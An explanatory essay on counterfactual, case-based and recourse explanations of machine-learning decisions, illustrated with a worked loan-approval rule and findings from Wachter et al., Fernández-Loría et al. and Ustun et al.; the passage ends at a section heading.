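# Counterfactual and case-based explanations of machine-learning decisions, and what they reveal about the model

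## Explaining one decision by a change or by a similar case

Counterfactual and case-based explanations both explain a single decision by a machine-learning model. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input values that would have changed the decision, such as "With an income of £37,500, you would have got the loan." A case-based explanation presents one or more other cases, usually from the training data, as grounds for the decision or as an illustration of it. For example, a lender might tell an applicant, "We also refused an earlier applicant whose income and debts were close to yours." A loan applicant can understand either explanation without knowing how the model computes its answer.

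Banks, insurers, employers and hospitals use machine-learning models to help decide about people. Such explanations are needed because these models get their behaviour from data on past cases, not from rules that somebody wrote down. A model may hold millions of interdependent values, which can be too much for a person to comprehend, as Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) point out in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. Yet the law often requires reasons. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) cite two examples in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*: US lenders must give a statement of reasons when they turn down an applicant, and EU data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic" behind certain automated decisions.

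### A model from outside and from inside

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". Each input is a list of features, which are recorded properties of a case such as income, debt, age or number of past accidents. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) describes the classifier as a learned function from feature values to labels. Often the function first produces a score, as in the loan models considered in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), where a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no.

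Suppose a bank looks at two features only, the applicant's yearly income I and existing debt D, both in thousands of pounds, and approves the loan when

2I − 3D ≥ 60.

We will call this the loan rule. Real credit models use more features and can rarely be reduced to one line of arithmetic, but this rule is small enough that anyone can check by hand what an explanation reveals about it and what it leaves out. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 5 scores 2 × 30 − 3 × 5 = 45, which is 15 below the threshold, so the bank refuses the loan.

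The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision changes. Here it is a straight line on a chart of income against debt. It passes through an income of £30,000 with no debt and an income of £45,000 with a debt of £10,000, so every extra £1,000 of debt requires another £1,500 of income. With fifty features, nobody can draw the boundary and it may bend, but the same definition applies.

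The formula does not specify how the bank's computer calculates the score. One program might double the income, triple the debt and subtract the second result from the first. Another might compute I − D and I − 2D and then add them. For the applicant, these intermediate values are 25 and 20, which add up to 45. The sum equals 2I − 3D for every applicant, so the two programs approve and refuse the same people. A tester who could only submit applications and see the scores and decisions could not tell which program the bank runs.

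The two programs share a decision rule, which is the mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of how the model computes it. They differ in their internal state, which covers everything between input and output. In a neural network, this includes the parameters (numbers fixed during training), the activations (intermediate values computed for a particular input) and the steps that combine them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes behavioural evaluation, which examines what a model does, from mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal representations and computations. Even someone who can inspect the whole network may find more than one mechanism that would explain its behaviour. In experiments on small networks that had learned simple logical functions, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several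 different circuits (parts of a network) that could each reproduce the same behaviour.

An explanation is faithful when it matches what the model does, but this can mean matching its internal steps or only its decision rule. "The program doubles the income" is true of the first program's internal steps but false of the second's. "An applicant with an income of 37.5 and a debt of 5 gets the loan" is true of both programs because it concerns only their shared decision rule.

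### Two counterfactuals for the refusal

There is more than one way to ask about a refusal. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, separate "why" questions, which call for the factors that led to a decision, from "why not" questions, which call for a change that would have altered it. Counterfactuals answer "why not". For the applicant with 30 and 5, the two simplest answers each change one feature and leave the other alone:

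- Had the income been 37.5, the score would have been 2 × 37.5 − 3 × 5 = 75 − 15 = 60, and the bank would have approved.
- Had the debt been 0, the score would have been 2 × 30 − 3 × 0 = 60, and the bank would have approved.

Both are valid counterfactuals, meaning altered inputs that change the model's decision. An income of 35 is not one, because it brings the score only to 55.

There are many other candidates. An income of 33 with a debt of 2 also scores exactly 60, as does every other point on the boundary, and every point beyond it scores above the threshold. Methods for generating counterfactuals therefore usually look for a small change, which requires a way to measure size. Clearing the debt is the smaller change in pounds, at £5,000 compared with £7,500 for raising the income. It is the larger change in proportion to what the applicant has now, because it removes the whole debt,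 while the income would rise by a quarter. The loan rule doesn't determine which measure to use, so somebody has to choose one.

A counterfactual also needs to name the new value. "If your income had been different, you would have got the loan" is false in general, because an income of 31 scores 47 and is still refused. The named value applies to this applicant at their current debt. Someone with the same income of 37.5 but a debt of 6 scores 57 and is refused. Amgoud and Cooper distinguish two forms of validity. A counterfactual is weakly valid if substituting its new values flips the decision in this particular case, and strongly valid if no case containing those values receives the original decision. "Income 37.5" is therefore only weakly valid. According to Amgoud and Cooper, nearly all existing methods guarantee only weak validity.

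### The same refusal explained by cases

Suppose the bank keeps records of earlier applications, and the refused applicant most like the present one had an income of 31 and a debt of 6, giving a score of 62 − 18 = 44. The bank can point to this person and say that it treated a similar application the same way. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, call such a case a nearest like neighbour. The nearest unlike neighbour is the most similar recorded case that received the opposite decision. Suppose this was an applicant with an income of 36 and a debt of 3, who scored 72 − 9 = 63 and got the loan.

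| Case | Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 30 | 5 | 45 | Refused |
| Counterfactual, higher income | 37.5 | 5 | 60 | Approved |
| Counterfactual, no debt | 30 | 0 | 60 | Approved |
| Similar refused applicant | 31 | 6 | 44 | Refused |
| Nearest unlike neighbour | 36 | 3 | 63 | Approved |

The last row is both a real case from the records and a valid counterfactual, since an applicant with those values gets the loan. Unlike the two computed counterfactuals, it had to be chosen from people who had actually applied, so this neighbour differs from the applicant in both features at once. The higher income alone would not have been enough (72 − 15 = 57), nor would the lower debt (60 − 9 = 51). The neighbour also scores 3 points above the threshold, so an applicant who treated those figures as the minimum would aim slightly too high.

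"Most similar" depends on a choice of measure, just as "smallest change" does. Suppose the records also include an approved applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 5, both in thousands of pounds. Adding up the differences in income and debt puts this person at a distance of 10 from the applicant, and the neighbour in the table at 6 + 2 = 8. If the bank counts each pound of debt three times, the distances become 10 and 12, so the nearer person is now the one with an income of 40, although the model has not changed. This example measures similarity on the recorded features, as some methods do. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes methods that measure it on the model's own activations, and these do need access to the model's internal state.

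Binns and colleagues wrote an example of such an explanation for a study of how people judge automated decisions. A fictional driver, Sarah, fails to qualify for an insurer's cheapest premium. The insurer tells Sarah that it drew on thousands of past cases and describes one of them, Claire, who was three years older, had a year more of driving experience, drove slightly more miles a month and made 25% of her trips at night, compared with Sarah's 20%. Claire had an accident the following year. Unlike in the loan example, Sarah learns what later happened to Claire but not what the insurer decided in Claire's case. Training data often record such outcomes, so a case can illustrate the evidence behind a prediction as well as the treatment of earlier customers.

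A third common format, feature attribution, gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known method. For a linear score whose features vary independently, the SHAP number is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and the average value. If the bank's average applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 4, income contributes 2 × (30 − 40) = −20 and debt contributes −3 × (5 − 4) = −3, which together account for the gap between the average score of 68 and the applicant's 45. If the average applicant has an income of 32 and a debt of 2, the contributions become −4 and −9, and debt is now the larger factor. Only the baseline differs between the two calculations, which is why Mittelstadt and colleagues stress the question "compared to what?". Neither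 calculation shows how much more income would have been enough. The counterfactual does, and it doesn't depend on who else applies, but neither it nor a neighbouring case measures how much each feature weighed in the refusal.

### What an explanation can be for

Whether such an explanation is good enough depends on what the person wants it for. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which proposed counterfactuals as explanations of automated decisions, lists three aims for the affected person, the person about whom the model decides: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what would have to change to get a better one in future. Verma and colleagues add a fourth purpose, which is to help the people who build models find and fix faults. An explanation that serves one of these purposes may not serve the others.

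Understanding is the loosest of them. The applicant wants to know what in the file led to the refusal, and may want nothing further.

To contest a decision, a person needs grounds to demand that the bank withdraw or review it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, require information that shows a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review. Suppose the applicant paid off the £5,000 last year and the bank's file is out of date. Then "had your debt been 0, you would have got the loan" is very useful, because the debt *is* 0 and the correct score is 60. If the debt is real, the same sentence gives no such grounds, but the applicant can use it as advice to pay off the debt and apply again. This third purpose, changing a future decision, is called recourse, a person's ability to get the decision they want by changing inputs within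 their control. Unlike contesting, recourse depends on the bank still using the same rule when the applicant comes back.

So the same true sentence about the decision rule can serve either purpose, depending on a fact about the applicant's debts that inspecting the model would not reveal.

Checking how the model works is usually a job for developers, auditors or regulators, and it concerns the model as a whole more than any one applicant. Verma and colleagues describe an image classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the background. That fault lies in the decision rule, and someone could in principle expose it from outside by changing the background and checking whether the label changes. Such tests cannot settle other questions, such as whether the bank's program computes I − D as an intermediate step. That kind of question matters little for a loan, but it matters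 more for a large network whose future behaviour somebody has to predict.

Four views bear on which of the four purposes an explanation can serve when nobody examines the model's internal state. Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactuals can help the affected person understand, contest and change decisions without anyone looking inside the model. Researchers on recourse hold that an explanation should name actions that this particular person can take, not just any change of input that would alter the decision. Advocates of case-based explanation hold that people understand a decision best by comparing it with examples. A method can retrieve these examples from the records or build the model around prototypes, which are stored or learned examples that the model compares with each new input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that Barez and colleagues survey, hold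 that knowing how a model reaches its outputs requires studying its parameters and activations.

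## The case for explaining decisions without opening the model

When Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, "explanation" usually meant an attempt to convey an algorithm's internal state or logic. Machine-learning researchers wanted such explanations to debug their models, and legal scholars wanted them to check whether decisions were lawful. Wachter and colleagues agreed that this work matters, but argued that someone turned down for a loan does not need it, because a useful explanation for that person describes how the decision depends on facts outside the model, such as income and debt.

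### Reasons to leave the model closed

Wachter and colleagues doubted that anyone could comprehensibly explain the logic behind a single decision, because the most advanced networks at the time had over ten million parameters and human working memory holds around seven items. Networks have become far larger since then, which strengthens this part of the case.

Companies also have reasons not to disclose their models. The details may be trade secrets or expose other people's data, and applicants who knew them could game the system. A single counterfactual reveals little about the model. An applicant who is told that an income of 37.5 would have been enough learns one point on the loan rule's decision boundary, and cannot work out the weights of 2 and 3 from it.

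The main alternative at the time was to fit a simple model that imitates the complex one near the case being explained. Wachter and colleagues object that the imitation may be arbitrarily inaccurate for other inputs, and that its estimates of how much a variable matters can vary widely even when there is only one variable. Nobody had yet worked out how to explain those limits to the public. A counterfactual has a narrower scope, but within that scope it is exactly right about the decision rule if someone has run the model on the changed input.

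Early AI programs gave explanations of roughly this kind. A program's explanation for recommending a tax cut might list high inflation and a trade deficit, which implies that it would not have recommended the cut if inflation had been lower. People wrote the rules for those programs and had to decide beforehand what counted as high inflation. A counterfactual needs no such rules, so it also works for a model that learned everything from data.

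### From theories of knowledge to the nearest input

Wachter and colleagues draw philosophical support from the theory of knowledge. In a traditional analysis, knowledge is justified true belief, which means that a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they have a good reason to believe it. The reason answers the question "Why do you believe that?", so it can serve as an explanation. Some philosophers add a condition called sensitivity, which requires that the person would not hold the belief if it were false. Someone who believes it is raining because they can see the rain meets this condition, but someone who believes it because it always rains on their birthday doesn't, since they would still believe it if the day were dry.

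The sensitivity condition ties a belief to its own truth. Wachter and colleagues keep its form but tie the belief to some other fact q: "If q were false, S would not believe p." In that case, they say, q explains why S believes p. For the loan, S is the bank's model, p is the refusal and q is the applicant's income of 30. The belief doesn't have to be sensible. In one of their examples, somebody trusts a person for being a Capricorn, and the star sign explains the trust although it has nothing to do with trustworthiness. For the same reason, a counterfactual can explain a bad model's decision, and people can state it without knowing what causes what in the outside world.

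Philosophers introduced sensitivity to help separate knowledge from lucky guesses. The changed condition can't do that, because it applies equally to correct and incorrect outputs. The theory of knowledge still offers a precedent for answering "why?" with "because otherwise it would have been different", which is about all the method needs, but it doesn't prove that counterfactuals are good explanations.

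"If q were false" also needs interpreting. An applicant who did not earn £30,000 might have earned £31,000, won the lottery or emigrated. Philosophers deal with this by considering only the possible worlds, or complete ways things could have been, that are most like the actual one. Under Wachter and colleagues' definition, an explanation describes a world in which certain variables take new values, all the others stay the same, and the model returns a different score. Ideally, this is the closest such world. In practice, each "world" is a row of input values, so a computer can calculate which is closest.

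### The search, step by step

Training a model means adjusting its weights until its outputs match the known answers. The counterfactual search uses the same machinery the other way round, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the input. It looks for the input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual input, x′ is the changed input, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y′ is the target output. The first term is large when the output is far from the target. The second, d, is the distance between the changed input and the real one. The number λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. If λ is small, the change to the input is small but the output may miss the target. Raising λ brings the output closer to the target but requires a bigger change.

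Wachter and colleagues start from a random x′, use a standard training algorithm to reduce the sum, then raise λ and repeat until the output is close enough to the target. The search can get stuck at a point that is better only than those nearby, so they run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

For the loan rule, the target is a score of 60, and suppose d is the squared straight-line distance on the chart of income against debt. With λ = 0.1, the best point is an income of 31.3 and a debt of 3.0, which scores only 53.5. The score rises to 58.9 with λ = 1 and 59.9 with λ = 10. As λ grows, the best point approaches an income of about 32.3 and a debt of about 1.5, the point on the boundary nearest to the applicant. The bank would still refuse somebody who scored 59.9, so a search like this should aim slightly past the threshold or check its answer by running the model.

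The phrase "without opening the black box" can mislead here. The training algorithm requires a measure of how the output responds to small changes in each input, and for a neural network the software calculates this from the weights. The affected person therefore gets no access to the model's internals, but the company that generates the explanation may need it.

### How the choice of distance changes the answer

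Wachter and colleagues tried the method on data about law students. They trained a small network to predict first-year average from race, earlier grade average and law school entrance exam score, with predictions scaled so that 0 is the average. The network had two hidden layers, or successive sets of intermediate values, with 20 units each. They report 941 weights, but that is the count for three such layers, and two would have 521. Either way, the network's internal state would be hard to describe to a student.

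The researchers asked what would have to change for each of five students to get a predicted score of exactly 0, and first measured the size of the change by plain squared distance. The data record race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search treated it as an ordinary number and returned values such as 0.3, −0.4 and −1.0, which are meaningless as race codes. So they ran the search once with race held at 0 and once with it held at 1, and kept the result closer to the student's original data.

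The grades then came out wrong, with an average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Grade averages vary over a few points and exam scores over tens of points, so a distance that treats one grade point like one exam point counts even a drastic change in grades as small. Dividing each change by how much that feature varies among students fixed the problem. The table gives the answers for two of the students under three distances.

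| Distance | Student predicted at 0.17 (grades 3.1, exam 39.0, white) | Student predicted at −0.77 (grades 3.3, exam 28.0, black) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, unscaled | Grades 1.5, exam 38.4, white | Grades 5.3, exam 28.9, white |
| Squared changes, scaled | Grades 3.0, exam 34.0, white | Grades 3.4, exam 33.4, white |
| Absolute changes, scaled | Grades 3.1, exam 34.0, white | Grades 3.3, exam 33.5, white |

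The student with a score of 0.17 was above average, so the search looked for changes that would lower the score. The answer went from halving the student's grades to taking five points off the exam result, even though the network and the student were the same.

The answers also exposed a bias. For both black students in the sample, the closest counterfactual changed their race to white and raised their exam score. Wachter and colleagues treat this as evidence that the prediction for those students depended on race, though not as proof of illegal discrimination. But an explanation that omits race does not show that the model ignores it. With scaled distances, the white students' explanations never mention race, even though they come from the same network. A student who received only such an explanation could easily conclude that race played no part.

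Wachter and colleagues recommend the distance in the table's last row as a first choice. It divides each feature's absolute change by that feature's median absolute deviation, then adds up the results. The median absolute deviation is the median of how far people's values are from the feature's median, and a few extreme values hardly affect it. Using a sum of absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

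They used this distance for a second network, which predicted the risk of diabetes in women of Pima heritage from eight variables. For one woman, a two-hour serum insulin level of 154.3 would have given a risk score of 0.51, against a target of 0.5. The explanation for another woman involved both insulin and plasma glucose. A sentence with one or two numbers is easier to understand than a network.

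The loan rule shows how the distance measure determines the answer. Suppose the typical spread among the bank's applicants is 10 for income and 2 for debt, in thousands of pounds. The table gives the distance from the refused applicant to each of three approved points, measured in three ways, with the smallest distance in each column in bold.

| Changed input | Straight-line distance | Total change in pounds (thousands) | Total change divided by spread |
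|---|---|---|---|
| Income 37.5, debt 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | **0.75** |
| Income 30, debt 0 | 5.0 | **5.0** | 2.5 |
| Income 32.3, debt 1.5 | **4.2** | 5.8 | 2.0 |

Reducing debt is more efficient when changes are measured in pounds, because each £1,000 off the debt adds 3 points and each £1,000 of extra income adds only 2. Raising income is far more efficient when changes are measured in spreads, since raising it by one spread adds 20 points, while reducing debt by one spread adds 6. Straight-line distance penalises any single large change, so the nearest point by that measure combines smaller changes to income and debt.

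If the bank had different clients, whose debts varied as much as their incomes, with a spread of 10 for each, clearing the debt would come first, with a distance of 0.5 against 0.75 for the change in income. Under the recommended distance, the other applicants therefore affect whether this applicant is told about the debt or the income, although they have no bearing on whether a counterfactual is true.

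Wachter and colleagues call their distance a starting point, to be refined for each subject and task, and they often prefer several different counterfactuals to a single closest one. The choice of distance matters more for images, because a bad choice can produce an adversarial example, a change too slight for people to notice that still flips the label. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, argue that later methods inherited this problem. They use robust vision models to measure distance, hoping to restrict the changes to ones that look meaningful.

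### Which features drove the decision

Several years before this proposal, Martens and Provost's *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* defined a similar kind of explanation for text. Its main example was advertising. Firms do not want their adverts next to pornography or hate speech, so a classifier screens billions of placements a day, and sometimes a publisher or manager wants to know why it blocked a page. A list of weights is of little use when the vocabulary has tens of thousands of words or more, because it doesn't show which combination of words led to the block.

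Martens and Provost define an explanation as a set of words in a document such that removing all of them changes the classification but removing only some does not. For one page that the model had labelled as adult content, the set had six words, including "erotic", "enter" and "welcome". Adult sites often open with a notice that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age, which would explain the otherwise surprising "welcome". The explanation was therefore informative about the pages as well as the classifier.

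Wachter and colleagues acknowledged this work as the closest to their own but thought it would not extend easily beyond documents. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) reply in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that it does. One can set any feature to a reference value, such as the average, instead of deleting a word. An explanation is then a set of features whose replacement changes the decision, where replacing only some of them would not.

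Suppose again that the bank's average applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 4. Replacing the refused applicant's income with 40 gives 80 − 15 = 65, and the bank approves. Replacing the debt with 4 gives 60 − 12 = 48, and the bank still refuses. The only explanation is therefore "refused because your income is below average". This identifies the feature responsible but doesn't show that an income of 37.5 would have been enough. If the average applicant instead has an income of 32 and a debt of 2, even replacing both features gives 58, so there is no explanation. The explanation depends on the reference value here, much as it depends on the distance in the other method.

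Fernández-Loría and colleagues aim more broadly to show that a feature can strongly affect a model's score without affecting the decision. They invent a system with three yes-or-no features, A, B and C, which acts when the score A + B + 10AC + 10BC is at least 1. When all three features are present (equal to 1), the score is 22. The feature attribution method SHAP averages each feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added, and gives A and B a weight of 6 each and C a weight of 10. Yet C can never change the decision. If A or B is present, the score is at least 1 even without C, and if both are absent, the score is 0 even with C. The only counterfactual explanation is therefore A and B together.

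Applying SHAP to the decision instead of the score improves the weights, which become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but they still don't show whether removing a feature would reverse the decision. A system that acts only when A and B are both present gets the same three weights, although removing either one reverses the decision only in that system. In another of their examples, a feature's positive and negative effects cancel out in the average, so it gets a weight of zero even though removing it alone reverses the decision.

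The same thing happens with real data. Fernández-Loría and colleagues took 71,938 loans from the lending platform Lending Club, trained a model to predict default and simulated a lender that refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 23%. SHAP ranked the loan amount as the most important feature for each of four refused applicants. One of them had six counterfactual explanations and another had fifteen, but the only explanation on both lists was that the loan was too large. The applicant with fifteen would have been approved with either a smaller loan or a higher income. If the lender's threshold had been 2.5 percentage points stricter, the applicant would have needed both. The SHAP weights, computed for those two features alone, would still have been 0.5 each.

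These results also depended on the reference value. When the researchers replaced each feature with the value they would expect for an otherwise similar approved applicant, the loan amount no longer appeared in the explanations for any of the four people. The applicant with six explanations was left with only one, an annual income $32,568 lower than expected.

In a further test, they simulated a firm that uses Facebook Likes to aim adverts at people over 50. One user the system would have targeted was 34. SHAP relies on sampling when there are many features, and in five runs it produced five different lists of this user's three most important pages, with only Paul McCartney on all of them. The counterfactual search took a tenth of a second and found, among other explanations, that the user would not have seen the advert if they had not Liked Paul McCartney. SHAP's lists became stable with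 eight times as many samples, so this part of the comparison is about how much computation SHAP needs more than about what attributions mean.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge that attribution methods were never designed to explain decisions. Their examples don't show that the attribution weights explain the model's score incorrectly.

### The objection that the statements are under-specified

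All these methods treat a possible world as a set of feature values. *Counterfactuals Without Worlds*, a 2026 paper, criticizes this approach and argues that many counterfactual explanations are "not false so much as under-specified". Showing that certain values change the classifier's decision answers what the paper calls a syntactic question about the model. Anyone who offers those values as an explanation, as advice or as grounds for a challenge also has to say what could have been different, why it would have mattered and for whom.

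The paper identifies three gaps, and "with an income of 37.5 you would have got the loan" has all of them. The applicant can't tell from it which alternatives the bank considered, for instance whether a smaller loan was possible. It holds the debt at 5 while the income rises, although the two may be connected. An applicant who reaches 37.5 by borrowing £2,000 to train for a better-paid job ends up with a debt of 7 and a score of 75 − 21 = 54, and is refused again. It also gives no information about whether this applicant can earn that much or whether the bank will still use the same rule next year.

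As a remedy, *Counterfactuals Without Worlds* proposes a "counterfactual contract", a six-item statement to accompany the explanation. The entries below show how a bank might fill in the items for the loan.

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Contrast | Approval of this loan, as opposed to refusal |
| Space of alternatives | Incomes and debts within the range of past applicants |
| Causal commitments | The debt stays at £5,000 while the income rises |
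| Admissible actions | A pay rise or a second job |
| Stability of the decision rule | The bank will keep the threshold of 60 for six months |
| Answerability | The bank is advising this applicant, who may hold it to the advice |

Philosophers had already objected to counterfactual explanations. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that whether a counterfactual is true depends on which possible worlds one counts as similar, and that this choice has ethical consequences. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, argue that a satisfactory explanation needs a causal equation to support its counterfactuals. For the loan, the natural candidate is the score, 2I − 3D. The applicant could use it to work out what income would be enough at any level of debt, but the bank would have to disclose its rule, which is one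 of the things counterfactuals were supposed to avoid.

Wachter and colleagues anticipated part of this, admitting that their method makes "naive assumptions that variables are independent of one another". They defend it on two grounds. First, people can use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes, and it is sensible to treat mistakes as independent. If the bank has wrongly recorded a debt of £5,000, correcting the entry doesn't change the applicant's income. Second, accurate causal models are hard to build, let alone explain to the public. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) still describes such models as often unknown in practice, so somebody has to estimate them from data or specify them with experts' help.

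They could add that their definition is more explicit than the objection allows. It states that all other variables stay constant, and it describes only what the model would do. Read this way, the sentence about an income of 37.5 is complete, and anyone with access to the model can check it. They also suggest considering what the person can do and which variables can change, and promise only that an applicant who follows the advice may "possibly" get a better decision under the current model.

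This is a good defence of counterfactuals as a way to check data and to see what the model responds to. It is weaker for advice, which Wachter and colleagues also list among their aims, because an applicant who acts on a counterfactual changes more of their circumstances than the one entry it mentions. The difficulty of causal modelling is also a weak objection to the contract, since a bank can state an assumption without being able to prove it. If the bank writes that it assumes the debt will stay at £5,000, an applicant who would have to borrow to get the better job can see that £37,500 is too low.

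## The case for naming changes a person can make

A counterfactual can be true but useless as advice. "Had you been ten years younger, you would have got the loan" may describe a model accurately, but the applicant can't become younger. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) therefore treat recourse, a person's ability to change a decision by changing things within their control, as an aim of its own, and assess it for a fixed model. The bank will keep refusing an applicant who has no recourse for as long as it uses that model, whatever the applicant does.

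Publishing the model would not solve this, because even a rule as short as the loan rule can leave some people with no way to satisfy it. Developers can also leave people without recourse through ordinary choices, such as including a feature that nobody can change, setting a stricter threshold, or using the model on a population unlike the one it was trained on. In other cases, recourse is technically possible but unrealistic, as when an applicant would have to raise their income from $50,000 to $1 million.

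### Searching for the cheapest action

Wachter and colleagues looked for the nearest input that produces the target output. Ustun and colleagues look for the cheapest action:

minimise cost(a; x)

subject to f(x + a) = approve, and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the person's current features, the action a is a list of changes to them, and A(x) is the set of actions feasible for someone with those features. An action must now change the decision, so one that only gets close to the threshold doesn't count.

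The set A(x) contains only changes that the person could make. An immutable feature, such as race, allows only a change of zero. Some features can change in only one direction, since a person can earn a doctorate but can't lose one. Values must also be realistic, so a person's number of credit cards can drop from five to three but must stay a whole number.

The method applies to linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, as the loan rule does. Ustun and colleagues turn the search into an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. They first list the permitted changes to each feature and give each change a cost and a switch that is either 0 or 1. The program then has three main constraints:

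- Each feature has exactly one switch on, which may be the one for "no change".
- The weighted changes add up to at least the person's shortfall.
- The total cost is the sum of the costs of the chosen changes.

Standard software finds the cheapest combination, and in their experiments this took less than a tenth of a second per person.

The applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 5 is 15 points short, so the second constraint becomes

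2 × (rise in income) + 3 × (fall in debt) ≥ 15.

Suppose the applicant can change both income and debt in steps of £1,000 and finds each pound of change equally hard. The easiest action is to clear the debt. To find alternatives, the program rules out actions that change exactly that combination of features and searches again, repeating this until it has enough or finds no more. Ustun and colleagues call the resulting list a flipset. The applicant's flipset has three entries. Only one of them mixes changes to income and debt, although two other mixtures would be equally hard.

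| Action | Cost (£ thousands) | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce debt from 5 to 0 | 5 | 60 |
| Raise income from 30 to 33 and reduce debt from 5 to 2 | 6 | 60 |
| Raise income from 30 to 38 | 8 | 61 |

Ustun and colleagues measure the difficulty of a change in population percentiles instead of pounds. For flipsets, difficulty depends on how much the change shrinks the share of people who are still ahead. Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income cuts that share from 50% to 45%, while moving from the 90th to the 95th halves it, from 10% to 5%. On their logarithmic scale, the second move is more than six times as hard. Unless an expert specifies otherwise, they assume that the same percentile move is equally hard for every feature.

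### Proving that no action exists

An integer program can prove that no feasible action would change the decision, while an ordinary counterfactual search that finds none may have missed one. Suppose the applicant can raise their income by at most £5,000 and pay off at most £1,000 of debt. Because the score is a weighted sum, they gain the most by making both changes in full, which adds 10 + 3 = 13 points. They need 15, so no feasible action gets them the loan.

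This proof depends on the limits. If the applicant could pay off £2,000, the gain would be 16 and the bank would approve. Ustun and colleagues recommend loose limits, so that nobody wrongly declares a case hopeless. The program will then propose some drastic actions, but their high difficulty scores make them easy to spot.

A linear classifier gives everyone recourse if people can change all its features and it doesn't give everyone the same answer. A single immutable feature can remove that guarantee. For example, if a model has ten yes-or-no features and approves only people who have all ten, anyone who lacks an immutable one will never get approval. Ustun and colleagues show that a classifier of this kind can be the most accurate one possible for its data.

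A non-linear model's decision boundary may bend, so the simple sum no longer works. Ustun and colleagues suggest fitting a linear model to the nearby part of the boundary. This may find useful actions, but it can't prove that none exist, because a person may be able to reach the real boundary at a point the approximation misses.

A more general check runs the model on every input the person could reach through feasible actions, known as the reachable set. If every result is a refusal, the person has no recourse, whatever kind of model it is. Researchers call this recourse verification or, as in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025), the study of fixed predictions. If amounts are restricted to whole thousands, the applicant with the tight limits can reach only 12 inputs, including the present one, and the best of them scores 58. Ten features with ten possible values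 each would give ten billion inputs to check. If amounts can vary continuously, checking a grid of values may also miss an approved input that lies between them.

The same enumeration can show how responsive the decision is to each feature. Suppose the applicant could reach any whole-thousand income from 31 to 40 with the debt unchanged. They would get the loan at three of those ten incomes (38, 39 and 40). With the income unchanged, they could reach five lower debts, but would get the loan only at a debt of zero. Low responsiveness to single features doesn't rule out recourse, however. If an applicant could add at most 5 to their income and take at most 4 off their debt, neither change alone would get them the loan, but making both in full would, with a score of 67.

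### What audits of credit models found

Ustun and colleagues used their program to audit several credit models. They measured difficulty by the largest percentile shift that the easiest action requires, so a score of 0.25 means that the person must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles.

The first audit used 30,000 credit card records with 16 features, and assumed that people could change only their education and their spending and payment patterns. The models were trained with different strengths of regularisation, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero and so leaves the model with fewer features. Strengthening the penalty had little effect on test error, but it raised the median cost of recourse from 0.20 to 0.39 and left some people with no recourse, which everyone had under weak penalties. The audit traced the problem to a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted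 on a loan. A lender could fix this by recording only recent defaults, but a developer who looked only at test error would have had no reason to make that change.

The second audit examined the effect of leaving people out of the training data. Ustun and colleagues trained one model on 112,500 credit records and another on the same records without the 14,380 people under 35. They set each model's threshold to approve 10% of people. For young adults, the median cost was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. The differences were smaller for other age groups. The possible actions and the approval rate were the same for both models, so the gap came from who was in the training data.

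In a third test, on 1,000 German credit records, men and women with the same repayment outcome and similar predicted risk could differ in how much they would have to change to get a different decision, although the model did not use gender.

These costs are meaningful only if the permitted actions are sensible. The second audit treated everything except age and number of dependants as changeable, including records of late payment. To help flip the model's decision, one flipset for a 28-year-old raises the number of payments 60 to 89 days overdue from zero to one, which no responsible adviser would suggest.

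Ustun and colleagues also state that these actions do not give the main reasons for a prediction and are not designed to show how the model operates. In the first audit, a record of past default left some people without recourse, but it could never appear in a flipset because it was immutable. A refused customer who did have recourse might read about payments and spending and never learn that an old default had counted against them. A flipset is faithful to the decision rule in the sense that each action on it would change the decision, other things being equal, but it can still omit the feature that mattered most. *From Explanation to Recommendation* accordingly proposes treating recourse as a recommendation problem instead of an explanation problem. It takes its ethical standards from the capability approach, which judges arrangements by what people are actually able to do and be.

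### Why people need a way to reverse decisions

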